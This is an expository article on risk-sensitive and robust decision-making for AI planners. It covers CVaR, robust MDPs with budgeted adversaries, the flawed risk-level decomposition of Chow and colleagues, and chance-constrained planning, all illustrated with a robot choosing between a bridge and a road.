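# Risk-Sensitive Objectives and Robust Optimization for AI Decisions under Known Uncertainty

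## Decisions under known and unknown uncertainty

Risk-sensitive objectives and robust optimization are methods for choosing actions when the results are uncertain and a bad result would do serious harm. In AI, they are alternatives to the usual goal of collecting the most reward on average. That goal suits a system that repeats a low-stakes decision many thousands of times, but it is less suitable for a surgical robot or a power grid controller. In those settings, one disaster can outweigh a long series of good runs, and a small error in the system's model of the world can turn the plan that seemed best into a bad one.

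### Markov decision processes and the average return

The standard mathematical description of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Each run of a policy produces a series of rewards, and their total is the return. Two runs of the same policy can have very different returns because the moves between states are partly random.

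Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual goal as a principle of maximum expected utility: pick the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over all the runs it could produce. For tasks with no fixed end, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, write this as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{P}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big],$$

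where $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ the transition probabilities, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average has a convenient property. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. This recursion, the Bellman equation, lets a computer start from a guess about every state and update the guesses until they stop changing, a procedure that belongs to dynamic programming. Several of the more cautious objectives lose this property, and with it the easy computation.

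Suppose a robot has to get to the far side of a river. It can take a bridge, with a return of 10 if it arrives and −20 if it falls, or a longer road, with a certain return of 5. If the probability of a fall is $p$, the bridge's expected return is $10(1-p)-20p = 10-30p$, which is higher than the road's only when $p$ is below 1/6. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 in the nominal model, the planner's single best estimate of the transition probabilities. The bridge's expected return is then 7, so a robot that maximizes expected return will take the bridge despite the estimated 10% chance of a fall.

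The planner here has a model to calculate with, but a reinforcement learning system starts without one and learns a policy by trial and error from its interactions with the environment. Deep reinforcement learning adds neural networks because a table with one entry per state is impractical when the state is a camera image. A network can estimate the values or output the actions directly, and actor–critic methods use one network for each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the change as keeping the Bellman equation as a guide while replacing exact tables with approximations, random samples, and training targets that rest partly on the network's own estimates. Two consequences matter for caution. Rare disasters seldom appear in the samples. For example, a robot that practises 20 crossings at $p = 0.1$ has about a 12% chance of never falling. Trial and error also takes so many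 attempts that training usually happens in a simulator, and the policy inherits the simulator's errors.

### Chance, ignorance and omission

The robot can do badly for three different reasons, and the remedies differ.

A crossing can fail through bad luck alone. Even if the probability $p$ of ending in the river is known to be exactly 0.1, one crossing in ten will fail on average. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data does not reduce it.

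The estimate of $p$ may also be wrong. If engineers have watched forty crossings and seen four falls, their best guess is 0.1, but the true rate could plausibly be 0.05 or 0.2. This is epistemic uncertainty, and observing more crossings would reduce it. In the Oxford thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2023) focuses on both kinds of uncertainty and notes that a method can guard against one while ignoring the other. A planner that prepares for the worst value of $p$, but still averages over luck within each value, guards against errors in the model but not against bad luck. This is reasonable for a policy that will run many times, since good and bad luck then even out, but less so for a patient who will undergo a treatment once. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive treatment plan that works best for most patients but harms a minority.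 A doctor may well prefer a milder plan with a slightly worse average outcome.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends partly on whether the unknown probabilities change over time. Benyamine and colleagues distinguish transition probabilities that are drawn once and then stay fixed from those that are redrawn at every step. A bridge with a hidden crack has the same unknown $p$ every day, so a fall is evidence about the next crossing. If $p$ varies with gusts of wind, a fall yesterday is little evidence about today. The distinction also affects computation. Finding the policy with the best average over several candidate models is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently) when the model stays fixed, but dynamic programming works when the model is redrawn at every step.

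Finally, the model may leave something out. The robot's model has no state for ice on the road. The road's "certain" 5 is an assumption that calculations inside the model can't test.

### Dietterich's address

Thomas Dietterich devoted his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) to this last gap. The published version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), distinguishes known unknowns, the uncertain features of the world that a system represents and can reason about, from unknown unknowns, the features that its model leaves out. Luck on the bridge and doubt about $p$ are known unknowns, while ice on the road is an unknown unknown.

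Dietterich (2017), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a talk on the same theme, gave two arguments that building a bigger model will not eliminate unknown unknowns. First, nobody can list all the preconditions or consequences of an action. Second, the error of a learned model grows with its complexity relative to the amount of data, so a designer with little data should deliberately leave some things out to keep the model simple.

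The address sets out eight ideas, which the talk divides into two groups. Four deal with errors in the model: robust optimization, regularization (a penalty on complex models), risk-sensitive objectives, and inference methods that tolerate imprecise probabilities. The other four deal with phenomena missing from the model: detecting when the model is failing, expanding it, learning causal relations, and running a portfolio of different models. Risk-sensitive objectives are therefore a defence against known unknowns. In the abstract of a talk at Edinburgh, Dietterich (2018) said that robust optimization and probabilistic inference can provide guarantees against known unknowns. For unknown unknowns, the abstract offers approaches but mentions probabilistic guarantees only for the special case of recognizing objects from categories that were absent in training.

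Model errors hurt optimizers in particular, partly because an optimizer typically pushes a plan outward until it reaches the boundary of what the model allows. In the talk, a plan is a pair of numbers $x_1, x_2$ that maximizes some objective subject to limits such as $ax_1 + bx_2 \le r$. If the true $a$ is slightly larger than the estimate, a plan on the boundary breaks the limit, while one from the interior would still have satisfied it. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, made the same point about engineered systems in general. Designs optimized for cost or weight end up near the edge of the feasible region, where a small change in operating conditions can cause a previously unseen failure.

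The edge is often also where the model is least accurate. Rigter describes this in systems that learn a model from a fixed set of data and then optimize a policy inside it. The policy drifts towards situations that the data do not cover, because the model can mistakenly predict good outcomes there. A robot choosing among twenty bridges with a noisy estimate of $p$ for each would have the same problem. If it picks the bridge with the lowest estimate, it will tend to pick one whose danger it has underestimated.

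Robust optimization responds by imagining an adversary. The planner chooses a plan, the adversary then sets every uncertain quantity to whatever value within its range hurts the plan most, and the planner looks for the plan that does best under this treatment. Dietterich's objection is that the results can be too conservative, and it is easy to see why: nature rarely arranges for everything to go wrong at once. The refinement, which the talk credits to the optimization researcher Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, is to give the adversary a limited budget $B$:

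$$\max_{x}\;\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} J(x;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_i\in U_i,\;\; \sum_i \delta_i\le B.$$

Here $J$ is the objective, each $\delta_i$ is the adversary's change to one uncertain quantity, and $U_i$ is the range allowed for that change. A budget of zero gives the nominal problem, and a very large budget gives the full worst case.

Suppose the robot has ten deliveries to make, each with its own bridge and its own road. Every bridge has an estimated $p$ of 0.1, but it could be as high as 0.25. An adversary with no budget limiting its changes sets all ten to 0.25. The ten crossings then yield 25 on average, while the ten roads yield 50, so the robot takes the roads. If the adversary can add only 0.3 to the ten probabilities combined, enough to raise two bridges to 0.25, the ten crossings still yield 61 on average and the robot crosses every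 bridge. The decision can therefore depend on the size of the budget, which somebody has to choose.

Some methods defined without an adversary are equivalent to optimizing against one with a limited budget. The talk cites a 2009 result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, who showed that a standard regularized classifier is equivalent to one trained against an adversary that can shift the training examples by a limited total amount. The same is true of optimizing conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the risk-sensitive objective that Dietterich recommended, which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. In the talk's example, changing the policy raises this average for the worst tenth of runs from 3.06 to 3.94. Dietterich listed CVaR as a defence against model error, and not only bad luck, because Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*,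 had proved that optimizing it amounts to planning against an adversary with a limited budget for distorting the transition probabilities.

The boundary between the two kinds of unknown has moved since the address. Looking back in 2024, Dietterich judged that foundation models, the large networks trained on very broad data, represent nearly everything their designers know about, though what they have learned may be unreliable. Some problems that once came from gaps in a model therefore now come from errors in what it has learned. The models still don't represent hazards that nobody has thought of.

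### The bridge under different objectives

The bridge and the road are simple enough to run through each objective by hand. The road is worth 5 throughout.

| Objective | Calculation for the bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, $p = 0.1$ | $10 - 3 = 7$ | Bridge |
| CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$, $p = 0.1$ | $(-20 + 10)/2 = -5$ | Road |
| Worst model, $p$ from 0.05 to 0.25 | $10 - 7.5 = 2.5$ | Road |
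| Falls capped at 5%, $p = 0.1$ | 10% is over the cap | Road |
| Falls capped at 10%, $p = 0.1$ | Within the cap, so the average of 7 decides | Bridge |
| Average over models, $p$ spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.25 | $10 - 4.5 = 5.5$ | Bridge |

CVaR is the average payoff over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, where $\alpha$ is the risk level. If ten of every hundred bridge crossings end in a fall, the worst twenty are those ten and ten safe ones, so the bridge's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is −5. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, the bridge's CVaR is $10 - 3/\alpha$, which exceeds the road's payoff of 5 only when $\alpha$ is above 0.6, so even fairly mild caution is enough to keep the robot on the road.

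The robust planner works with an uncertainty set, the collection of models it treats as possible. Its decision here depends only on the highest $p$ in that set, not on how likely 0.25 is compared with 0.1. If $p$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 instead, the worst average would be 5.5 and the robot would cross.

A cap on the probability of failure (a chance constraint) has a different weakness. It limits how often the robot falls but doesn't account for how bad a fall is. If a fall counted as −30 instead of −20, the bridge would still satisfy the 10% cap, and with an average of 6 the robot would still take it, even though the CVaR would drop from −5 to −10.

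Averaging over models uses the same range of $p$ as the robust planner but reaches the opposite answer. For a single crossing only the mean of $p$ matters, so a uniform distribution from 0.05 to 0.25 gives the same expected return, 5.5, as knowing that $p$ is 0.15. Benyamine and colleagues use one formula to cover all the degrees of caution between this average and the worst case of 2.5. They treat the model itself as random and apply a risk measure to the expected return. For example, under the uniform distribution, CVaR over the worst fifth of *models* gives the bridge 3.1, much higher than the −5 for the worst fifth of *crossings*.

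None of these calculations helps if ice has closed the road. The closure would affect the cautious planners, because their caution led them to choose the road. Planning for the worst case also doesn't protect against a value of $p$ outside the assumed set. A planner that trusts the range 0.05 to 0.15 crosses, expecting an average of at least 5.5, but if $p$ is really 0.3, its average is 1.

### Where the four views divide

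Four views of what a planner should optimize run through the literature:

- Optimize the worst outcomes, usually through CVaR, because a run that ends in disaster is what people actually fear.
- Optimize against the worst plausible model, as a robust MDP does, because the planner's probabilities are themselves doubtful.
- Maximize the average subject to a cap on the probability of failure, because a limit on accidents is something that engineers and regulators can state and check.
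- Average over many models, as in domain randomization (training one policy on many randomly varied simulations), because preparing for the worst wastes too much return.

These approaches differ partly in principle. The robust approach takes what Rigter calls a Knightian view, after the economist Frank Knight, in which the planner does not have to assign a probability to each model. Averaging over models requires those probabilities. A cap on failures requires a clear definition of failure, and CVaR requires a number for how bad each failure is.

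The remaining disputes are about evidence. Computing a worst case for a robot with two options is easier than estimating one with a neural network whose training data contains few falls. Caution also lowers average return, by 2 points in the bridge example, and whether anyone will accept that loss depends on how large it is in realistic tasks. These methods all take their description of the uncertainty as given, so it matters a lot how they behave when that description is wrong. It is also unclear whether methods designed for robots and inventories work for language models, where the "return" is often a score from another learned model.

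## Optimizing the worst outcomes: conditional value-at-risk

Good runs often can't make up for bad ones, and then the average is a poor guide. Dietterich gave the examples of investing for retirement and protecting an endangered species. A conservation policy could have a good expected result even though the species dies out in a quarter of the runs, and no later run would bring it back. A saver retires only once and can't draw on other savers' gains. The case for optimizing the worst outcomes is strongest for losses like these, which are permanent and leave no chance to try again.

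A larger penalty for disasters can also keep the robot off the bridge, even if it still maximizes the average. If a fall from the bridge counted as −50 instead of −20, the bridge's average would drop to 4 and the robot would take the road. But somebody then has to decide how much each size of loss should count. According to *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Howard and Matheson were the first to study risk-sensitive MDPs, in 1972. They took this approach, using an exponential function of the total reward so that large losses counted more than in proportion to their size. CVaR leaves the rewards unchanged and instead requires choosing one number, the risk level α.

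### From VaR to CVaR

An older measure, value-at-risk (VaR), is the return that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs fall below:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\sup\{z:\Pr(Z<z)\le\alpha\},$$

where $Z$ is the return of a run. With a 10% chance of a fall and $\alpha = 0.2$, the bridge's VaR is 10, because only a tenth of crossings return less than 10. It would still be 10 if a fall cost 2,000. The CVaR would drop from −5 to −995, since it averages over the bad runs and so depends on how bad they are.

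"The average over the worst fraction α" needs some care when many runs have the same return. Averaging all the crossings at or below the VaR of 10 would include every crossing and give 7 instead of −5. A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, a paper of 2000 about financial portfolios, takes care of this. For returns, it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{z}\left\{z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-Z)^+\big]\right\},$$

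where $(z-Z)^+$ is the amount by which a run falls short of a target $z$, or zero if it doesn't. For the bridge at $\alpha = 0.2$, the expression in braces equals $0.5z-10$ for targets between −20 and 10, and it decreases for higher targets. The maximum is therefore −5, at $z = 10$. The best target is always a VaR, so one calculation gives both measures.

The formula lets a planner search over plans and targets together. Without it, the planner would have to find the quantile again for each plan before averaging below it, because the worst fraction contains different runs for different plans. When the uncertainty is represented by a finite list of scenarios, the joint search often becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently at large scale. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) stressed this advantage in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

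Once the target in the CVaR formula is fixed, any return above it adds nothing, while each point of shortfall subtracts $1/\alpha$ points, so maximizing CVaR can sacrifice high returns. In Dietterich's example, the policy that improved the worst tenth of runs gave up a significant amount of high returns. Chow and colleagues mention a related objective that combines the mean with CVaR. This would restore some value to good runs but require choosing a second parameter.

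### What makes a measure coherent

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, gives a version for returns:

- Monotonicity: if one plan never returns less than another, its score is at least as high.
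- Translation invariance: a certain bonus of $c$ raises the score by $c$.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every return doubles the score.
- Concavity: a blend of two uncertain returns scores at least as high as the same blend of their separate scores.

Homogeneity and concavity together imply that the score of a sum is at least the sum of the scores, so pooling risks never makes them look worse. CVaR has all four properties, but VaR violates concavity. Suppose two robots each cross their own bridge with an independent 10% chance of a fall. At $\alpha = 0.15$, each robot's VaR is 10, which suggests no danger. But the chance that at least one falls is 19%, so the VaR of their combined return is −10, far below the sum of 20. A safety check that used each robot's VaR separately would miss a risk that the pair's VaR reveals. CVaR is −10 for each robot and −12 for the two together, which is above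 the sum of −20.

Coherence also leads from risk to robustness. When the number of outcomes is finite, every coherent measure equals the lowest average return over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains all the distributions that make no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as in the original:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\frac1\alpha,\;\;\mathbb{E}[\xi]=1.$$

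In the dual form of CVaR, an adversary multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight $\xi$, choosing the weights to make the average outcome as low as possible. The new probabilities must add up to 1, and no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. The adversary therefore gives the maximum weight to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes and zero weight to the rest, and the resulting average is the CVaR.

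### An adversary with a budget for each run

Chow and colleagues applied the dual form to whole runs of an MDP. Fix a policy, and let $\omega = (x_0,\dots,x_T)$ be the states that one run passes through. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. An adversary now multiplies the probability of each step by some factor $\delta_t \ge 0$, subject to two rules. The altered probabilities out of each state must still add up to 1, and the factors along any run must satisfy

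$$\delta(\omega)=\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\eta.$$

The altered probability of the run is its original probability times $\delta(\omega)$. Because the altered probabilities of all runs sum to 1, the average of $\delta(\omega)$ under the original model is 1. The adversary therefore gives every run a weight between 0 and $\eta$, with an average weight of 1. These are the weights that the dual form allows when $\eta = 1/\alpha$.

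Conversely, any such set of weights on runs determines the altered probability of each step, which is the altered probability of the run up to that step divided by that of the run up to the step before. So the CVaR of a policy at level $\alpha$ equals its worst average return when an adversary may make any run up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely. The original paper's notation lets each factor depend only on the current and next states, but the adversary generally has to consider the whole run so far, as Grand-Clément's treatment makes clear.

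In the bridge example, $\alpha = 0.2$ lets the adversary multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 5. The adversary can therefore raise the probability of a fall from 0.1 to 0.5, which makes the average return $0.5\times(-20)+0.5\times 10=-5$, the same as the CVaR.

This gives a guarantee about model error. If the true environment makes no run more than five times as likely as the model does, the policy's true average is at least its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$. The guarantee protects less on longer runs because errors at each step multiply. If the model understates the probability of each step in some run by a factor of 1.05, it understates the probability of the whole run by a factor of more than 5 after 33 steps. Long tasks therefore need a small $\alpha$ or an accurate model. The guarantee also doesn't cover events that the model treats as impossible, because any multiple of zero is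 still zero.

### The best action can depend on the past

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one, which is all we have covered so far. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* notes that CVaR is tractable in one-stage problems, but that the usual Bellman equations fail for sequential decisions.

For example, suppose the robot has a 10% chance of damaging its cargo on the way to the river, which reduces its return by 30. At the river, it chooses between the same bridge and road as before. Its four possible plans each have a different CVaR of the total return at $\alpha = 0.2$.

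| After damage | Without damage | CVaR of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Road | −10 |
| Bridge | Road | −9 |
| Road | Bridge | −21 |
| Bridge | Bridge | −20 |

The best plan is to cross the bridge after damage and take the road otherwise. The robot has the same position, options and odds in both cases, and only the reward so far differs. A damaged run is in the worst fifth whatever happens next, so only its average matters, and the bridge has the better average. An undamaged run can stay out of the worst fifth if the robot avoids a fall.

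The plan is also inconsistent over time. If the robot stops at the river with damaged cargo and recalculates CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ for the rest of the trip, it gets −5 for the bridge and 5 for the road, so it would abandon the plan that was best when it set out. This violates the ordinary Bellman equation's assumption that the best plan from the start remains best at every later state.

Some people would regard this as a defect in the objective as well as an obstacle to computing it, because a robot that takes more risks after an accident resembles a gambler chasing losses. The defence is that the plan does what the designer requested, which was to make the average outcome of the worst fifth of whole runs as good as possible.

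### Applying the risk measure at every step

CVaR is static when it is applied once to the total return, as it is here. A dynamic, or nested, measure applies CVaR at every step to the next reward plus the already risk-adjusted value of the next state. With cargo damage, the nested calculation selects the road at the river in both cases, since 5 is greater than −5. The robot never has a reason to change its plan, and dynamic programming works again.

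As Grand-Clément explains, nested CVaR is equivalent to a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, where the adversary can choose separately for each state and action. At every step, it can multiply the probability of any next state by up to $1/\alpha$. In static CVaR, that limit applies to the product of these factors over the entire run, so the adversary can't use the full factor at every step.

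The difference grows quickly. If the robot crosses ten bridges in a row, each with a 10% chance of a fall, and someone pulls it out after each fall, its total return averages 70. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the static CVaR of that return is about 27. The nested value is −50, which is what the return would average if the chance of a fall were 50% at every bridge.

Nested values also depend on when the results arrive. If ten robots crossed those ten bridges at the same moment, the total would have the same distribution as before, but the nested value would be 27 instead of −50 because there would be only one step. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the only nested measures that avoid this problem are the entropic ones, which use an exponential function much as Howard and Matheson did. The only coherent measures among them are the two extremes, the plain average and the worst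 possible return. A designer who wants moderate, coherent caution must therefore give up either simple dynamic programming or a score that depends only on the distribution of total returns.

### An algorithm that tracked the risk level

Chow and colleagues tried to keep static CVaR and restore dynamic programming by adding information to the state. They started from a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler in which, when the adversary multiplies the probability of a next state by $\xi$, the CVaR of the remaining run from that state must be computed at level $\alpha\xi$ instead of $\alpha$.

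In the cargo example with $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary multiplies the probability of damage by 5, so the risk level after damage becomes 1, which is the ordinary average. The probability of no damage falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a factor of 5/9, so the risk level there becomes about 0.11, which is more cautious than the initial 0.2. The bridge is better at level 1 and the road is better at level 0.11, which matches the best plan in the table. The risk level, a single number between 0 and 1, seems to contain everything about the past that matters.

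The algorithm, restated here for rewards instead of costs, works as follows.

1. Treat the pair $(x,y)$ as the state, where $x$ is the original state and $y$ the current risk level. Let $V(x,y)$ stand for the best achievable CVaR at level $y$ from $x$.
2. Start with a guess for $V$ and update it repeatedly with

$$V(x,y)\leftarrow\max_a\Big[r(x,a)+\gamma\min_{\xi}\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,\xi(x')\,V\big(x',\,y\,\xi(x')\big)\Big],$$

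   where the weights $\xi$ lie between 0 and $1/y$ and average 1.

3. Because $y$ is continuous, store values only for a grid of risk levels and interpolate between them. The algorithm interpolates $yV(x,y)$, since for a discrete return the product of $y$ and the CVaR at level $y$ is piecewise linear in $y$. This also turns the inner minimization into a linear program.
4. To act, begin at $y=\alpha$, take the maximizing action, observe the next state, and multiply $y$ by the weight that the adversary gave to that state.

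Each update multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge. The paper stated that they converged to the true optimum, apart from a grid error that a finer grid could make as small as desired. It also stated that one run of the algorithm gave the best policy for every starting state and every risk level.

Chow and colleagues tested conditional value-at-risk optimization on a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction. They planned on the original map, then shifted obstacles at random to imitate map errors and ran each policy 400 times. The policy that maximized the average failed more than 120 times. The policy for $\alpha = 0.11$ failed only 5 times, and the cost of its successful trips was only about 4% higher. However, these results come from a single map.

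The robustness theorem doesn't fully explain the result. A shifted obstacle can cause a crash in a cell where the original map gave a crash zero probability, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The cautious policy probably did well because it kept its distance from obstacles to allow for stray moves, and that distance also allowed for errors in the map.

### An illegitimate swap

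Eight years later, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm can be wrong no matter how fine the grid is, because it takes the maximum and the minimum in the wrong order.

In the real problem, the robot commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the weights that hurt that policy most. In the algorithm, the maximization over later actions sits inside the minimization over weights, so those actions can adapt to whatever weights the adversary is considering. But the weights are a device for calculating CVaR, and the robot never observes them. Moving the maximum inside can only raise the value:

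$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}^{\pi}_{y_s}\;\le\;\min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\max_{a}\,\mathrm{CVaR}^{a}_{y_s}.$$

Here $\zeta_s$ is the probability that the adversary assigns to state $s$, and $y_s$ is the resulting risk level in that state. Chow and colleagues had assumed that the two sides were equal.

In the counterexample, a robot starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In B, it receives a reward of 10. In A, it chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The risk level is $\alpha = 0.5$.

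With the safe action, half of the runs return 0 and half return 10, so the worst half averages 0. With the gamble, a fifth of all runs return −50, and the rest of the worst half return 10, for an average of −14. The safe policy is best, with a CVaR of 0.

The algorithm gives 4. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that the adversary assigns to A, which is also the risk level in A. The safe action makes the whole problem worth $10-10\zeta$, so if the robot always played safe, the adversary would choose $\zeta=1$ and reduce the value to 0. But as $\zeta$ approaches 1, the criterion in A approaches the ordinary average, which is 40 for the gamble. The gamble makes the whole problem worth $90\zeta-50$ for $\zeta$ above 0.4, so the algorithm switches to it at $\zeta=0.6$, where both actions give 4. The adversary can't reduce the value below that. No actual policy achieves 4, because the algorithm gets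 it by playing safe for some values of $\zeta$ and gambling for others.

At $\zeta=0.6$, the two actions in A are tied. An implementation that broke the tie in favour of the gamble would select a policy whose true CVaR is −14 but report it as 4.

Many others had relied on the decomposition. Rigter and colleagues, for example, had extended the method in 2021 to MDPs with unknown parameters. Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms whose claims of optimality fail for the same reason, and note that the result also affects work on motion planning for automated vehicles. These algorithms no longer guarantee that the policy is optimal or that the reported CVaR is correct, but some of their policies may still be good. The low crash count on the grid map still stands because it was measured directly.

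The error doesn't affect the equivalence between CVaR and the budgeted adversary, because that equivalence concerns the value of a policy and involves no swap. The decomposition also remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the hypothetical weights. Hau and colleagues suggest that this is why the error went unnoticed for so long. They also show that a similar decomposition does find optimal policies for VaR, which ignores the size of a disaster. VaR's formula has a maximum over the risk levels where CVaR's has a minimum, and swapping two maximizations doesn't change the result.

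### Why one policy can't serve every risk level

Hau and colleagues showed that the method fails, and Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examined how. They compare the value that dynamic programming gives a policy that acts on the risk level with the true CVaR of the behaviour the policy produces. They call the difference the evaluation gap and prove that it is never negative. The method can therefore overstate a policy's safety but never understate it, which is the worse kind of error for a tool meant to prevent disasters.

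A gap appears when the true worst case requires a risk level at which the policy would have acted differently. In the example with A and B, suppose the robot plays safe in A. The worst half of its runs is then every run through A. To represent this, the adversary must double the probability of A, which raises the risk level there from 0.5 to 1, where the stored policy gambles. Dynamic programming therefore can't represent the worst case for the safe behaviour, and the value it computes is too high. Policies that ignore the risk level never have this conflict, so the method evaluates them correctly.

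Godbout and Durand then showed that the approach cannot provide a single policy that is optimal for every initial risk level, the feature that had made it so attractive. In their counterexample, taken from Hau and colleagues, the best of three actions in the critical state depends on the initial risk level $\alpha$. It is $a_2$ for an initial $\alpha$ of 0.25, $a_3$ for 0.5 and $a_1$ for 0.75. Yet in all three cases, the risk level on reaching that state can be 0.5. A rule that uses only the state and the current risk level would therefore have to choose three different actions from the same inputs. Better optimization can't fix this, because the rule lacks the information needed to distinguish the three cases.

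They recommend computing a separate policy for each risk level of interest. It is still an open question whether the decomposition can be repaired for a single level. In particular, they ask whether every policy that depends on the past has an equivalent policy that acts on the risk level and has no evaluation gap.

### Tracking the reward so far

There is an older way to optimize static CVaR, and Hau and colleagues confirm that their result leaves it intact. It adds the accumulated reward to the state instead of the risk level. Bäuerle and Ott described a version in 2011. The method follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which turns the problem into

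$$\max_{z}\,\max_{\pi}\left\{z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[(z-Z)^+\big]\right\}.$$

The problem maximizes over both the policy and the target $z$, so the order of the two maximizations doesn't matter. For a fixed $z$, the inner problem is to minimize the average shortfall below $z$, which depends only on the final total reward. If the state includes the reward so far, the planner can apply the shortfall as a penalty at the end of the run and use the usual Bellman recursion. An outer search then finds the best $z$.

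In the cargo example, the best target is 5. After damage, the average shortfall is 28 on the bridge and 30 on the road, so the robot crosses the bridge. Without damage, the average shortfall is 2.5 on the bridge and 0 on the road, so the robot takes the road. Damage occurs in a tenth of runs, so the expected shortfall is $0.1 \times 28 = 2.8$ and the objective is $5-2.8/0.2=-9$, the best value in the table. In the example with A and B, the same procedure gives the correct answer of 0.

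Once the target is fixed, the plan no longer changes along the way. A robot that reaches the river with damaged cargo still has to minimize its shortfall below 5, and crossing the bridge still does that. The inconsistency arose only because the robot restarted the CVaR calculation at the river, with a new target for the rest of the trip.

The drawback of tracking accumulated reward is the extra computation. Accumulated reward is continuous, and its range varies by problem, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid of risk levels can be used in any domain. Tracking reward also requires a separate target and policy for each value of $\alpha$. Chow and colleagues had turned to risk levels partly to avoid these problems, and Godbout and Durand still consider the bounded range a practical advantage. A planner with a small, known model can usually handle the extra computation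 and get the right answer. Systems that learn with neural networks have the further problem that only a fraction $\alpha$ of their sampled runs fall in the tail they are trying to improve.

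## Limiting the probability of failure: chance-constrained planning

A planner that maximizes an average or a CVaR needs a numerical penalty for failure, which can be hard to set. Nobody knows, for example, how many metres of driving would equal the loss of a Mars rover. But operators can often say how much risk they will accept. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity reached Mars, ground controllers compared the estimated probability of a safe landing with a threshold to decide whether to correct the course. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, according to *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014). A chance constraint puts such a limit into the planning problem, and the planner optimizes its objective within that limit.

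The alternative is to pick a penalty for failure and hope that it gives an acceptable failure rate. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013) tested three penalties on a simulated vehicle that had to get past an obstacle, using 100 random obstacle positions for each penalty. At a penalty of 1, the vehicle always drove straight through the obstacle, because the objective penalized a collision less than a detour. At 10, the failure probability ranged from 9.6% to 100% depending on the obstacle's position, and even at 100 it ranged from 0.9% to 12%.

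That variation is appropriate if a collision really costs 10, because the planner should then accept more risk where avoiding a collision adds more cost. The paper concedes that penalties suit users who care mainly about the cost of failure. A limit on the probability of failure makes more sense when any penalty would be a guess and the mission requirements already specify an acceptable failure rate.

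### A limit on each step or on the whole mission

Charnes and Cooper introduced chance-constrained programming in 1959, and in the 1970s researchers combined it with dynamic programming to manage water reservoirs. For an MDP, the designer marks a set $F$ of states as failures. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, state the problem as

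$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr{}^{\pi}\big(s_t\in F\text{ for some }t\big)\le\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the highest acceptable probability of failure. If no policy satisfies the limit, they look for the least risky one.

This is a joint constraint because it covers the whole mission. A limit on each step is easier to check but much weaker. If a mission has 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of failure, the mission fails about 39% of the time.

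With a joint constraint, the remaining risk allowance changes as the mission proceeds. Suppose the limit is 20% and the first of two river crossings has a 15% risk. A robot that survives the first crossing can accept a risk of about 5.9% on the second, since $0.15+0.85\times0.059\approx0.20$. If the operator instead allowed a 20% risk on the second crossing, the total risk could reach 32%. The algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues therefore updates the allowance after every action.

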